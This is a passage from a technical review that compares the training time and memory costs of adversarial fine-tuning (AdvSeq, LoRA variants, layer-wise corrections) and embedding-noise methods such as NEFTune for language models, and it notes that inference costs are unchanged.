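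LoRA could increase AdvSeq's memory use relative to standard fine-tuning. If the fixed 30% of BART's memory were split equally among weights, gradients and two optimizer averages, LoRA would keep only the weights, or 7.5%. Standard fine-tuning would then need 0.775 times as much memory as it does without LoRA, and AdvSeq would need 1.475 times that same baseline. AdvSeq would therefore use 1.9 times as much memory as standard fine-tuning, instead of 1.7.

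In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) trained a pretrained image classifier against adversarial images, both with LoRA and by updating all the weights. LoRA reduced peak memory by only about 6%, from 6.55 to 6.13 GiB, because activations took up most of the memory. It also increased the time per step from 1.12 to 1.63 seconds and lowered accuracy on attacked images from 43.6% to 41.6%.

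He and colleagues found much the same with language models used as classifiers. Their measurements use eight search steps per update:

| Model | Trained weights | Perturbed vectors | Seconds per step | Peak memory, GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | All | Hidden states | 0.65 | 25.4 |
| | LoRA | Embeddings | 0.79 | 25.3 |
| | Correction at one layer | Hidden states | 0.44 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | All | Hidden states | 0.65 | 56.4 |
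| | LoRA | Embeddings | 0.86 | 51.2 |
| | Correction at one layer | Hidden states | 0.57 | 14.8 |

The third method trains a small correction to the hidden states at one layer. The backward pass can stop at that layer instead of continuing to the embeddings, which saves time and memory but moderately reduces robustness, according to He and colleagues. For BART, perturbing a middle layer would similarly shorten the backward pass during the search for perturbations, and Wu and colleagues got their best results by perturbing layer 8.

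Other recent papers report much lower overheads than AdvSeq's, though under conditions that partly hide the extra work. Cohen and colleagues measured 30–39% more time per batch for one of their methods and at most 0.15% more memory for any of them. They trained classifiers on short customer-service questions, and the slower method computes its altered sentences in advance, so the time per batch may not include the time spent searching for those sentences.

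*Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that one search step adds about 66% to the computation, but reports a much smaller increase in measured time. The estimate omits the backward pass to the embeddings, which He and colleagues estimate requires as much computation as a forward pass. The experiments moved data between GPUs and main memory during training. If those transfers took up much of the training time, the extra computation would have increased the total time by relatively little.

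Perturbing only part of each batch also saves time. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) applies one of its attacks to a quarter of the examples and another to an eighth, with one search step each. If AdvSeq built its samples for only a quarter of each batch and skipped the random-noise comparison for the rest, its average training time would fall from 4 times that of standard fine-tuning to 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.75 times. It is unknown how much of its benefit would remain.

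### Random embedding noise in large language models

Random noise is used more widely than adversarial search in recent fine-tuning, partly because it takes little computation. *NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) adds noise to the embeddings while training a language model to follow instructions. Unlike R3F, it does not need to compare its predictions with clean ones, so it adds almost no computation. It raised the score of LLaMA-2-7B, a decoder-only model, from 29.79% to 64.69% on AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to judge answers.

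Later tests found much smaller benefits. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) notes that NEFTune offers no gains on the OpenLLM benchmarks. In *Ambient LLMs* (2026), three noise levels improved the overall result for OLMo-3-7B by 0.1%, 0.8% and 0.2%. The original gain may therefore reflect the style of answer that AlpacaEval rewards more than the model's knowledge or reasoning.

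*Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) also adds noise inside selected layers. This often beats fine-tuning without noise, but the results depend on the task, the model and the choice of layers. Finding good settings takes several training runs, which can use up much of the time saved by avoiding a gradient search.

### Cost at inference

All the extra time and memory is used during training. A BART model trained with AdvSeq has the same layers and number of weights as one trained in the standard way, and it receives no perturbations when it writes a summary. It therefore needs the same time and memory per token, and its total running time changes only if its summaries change in length.
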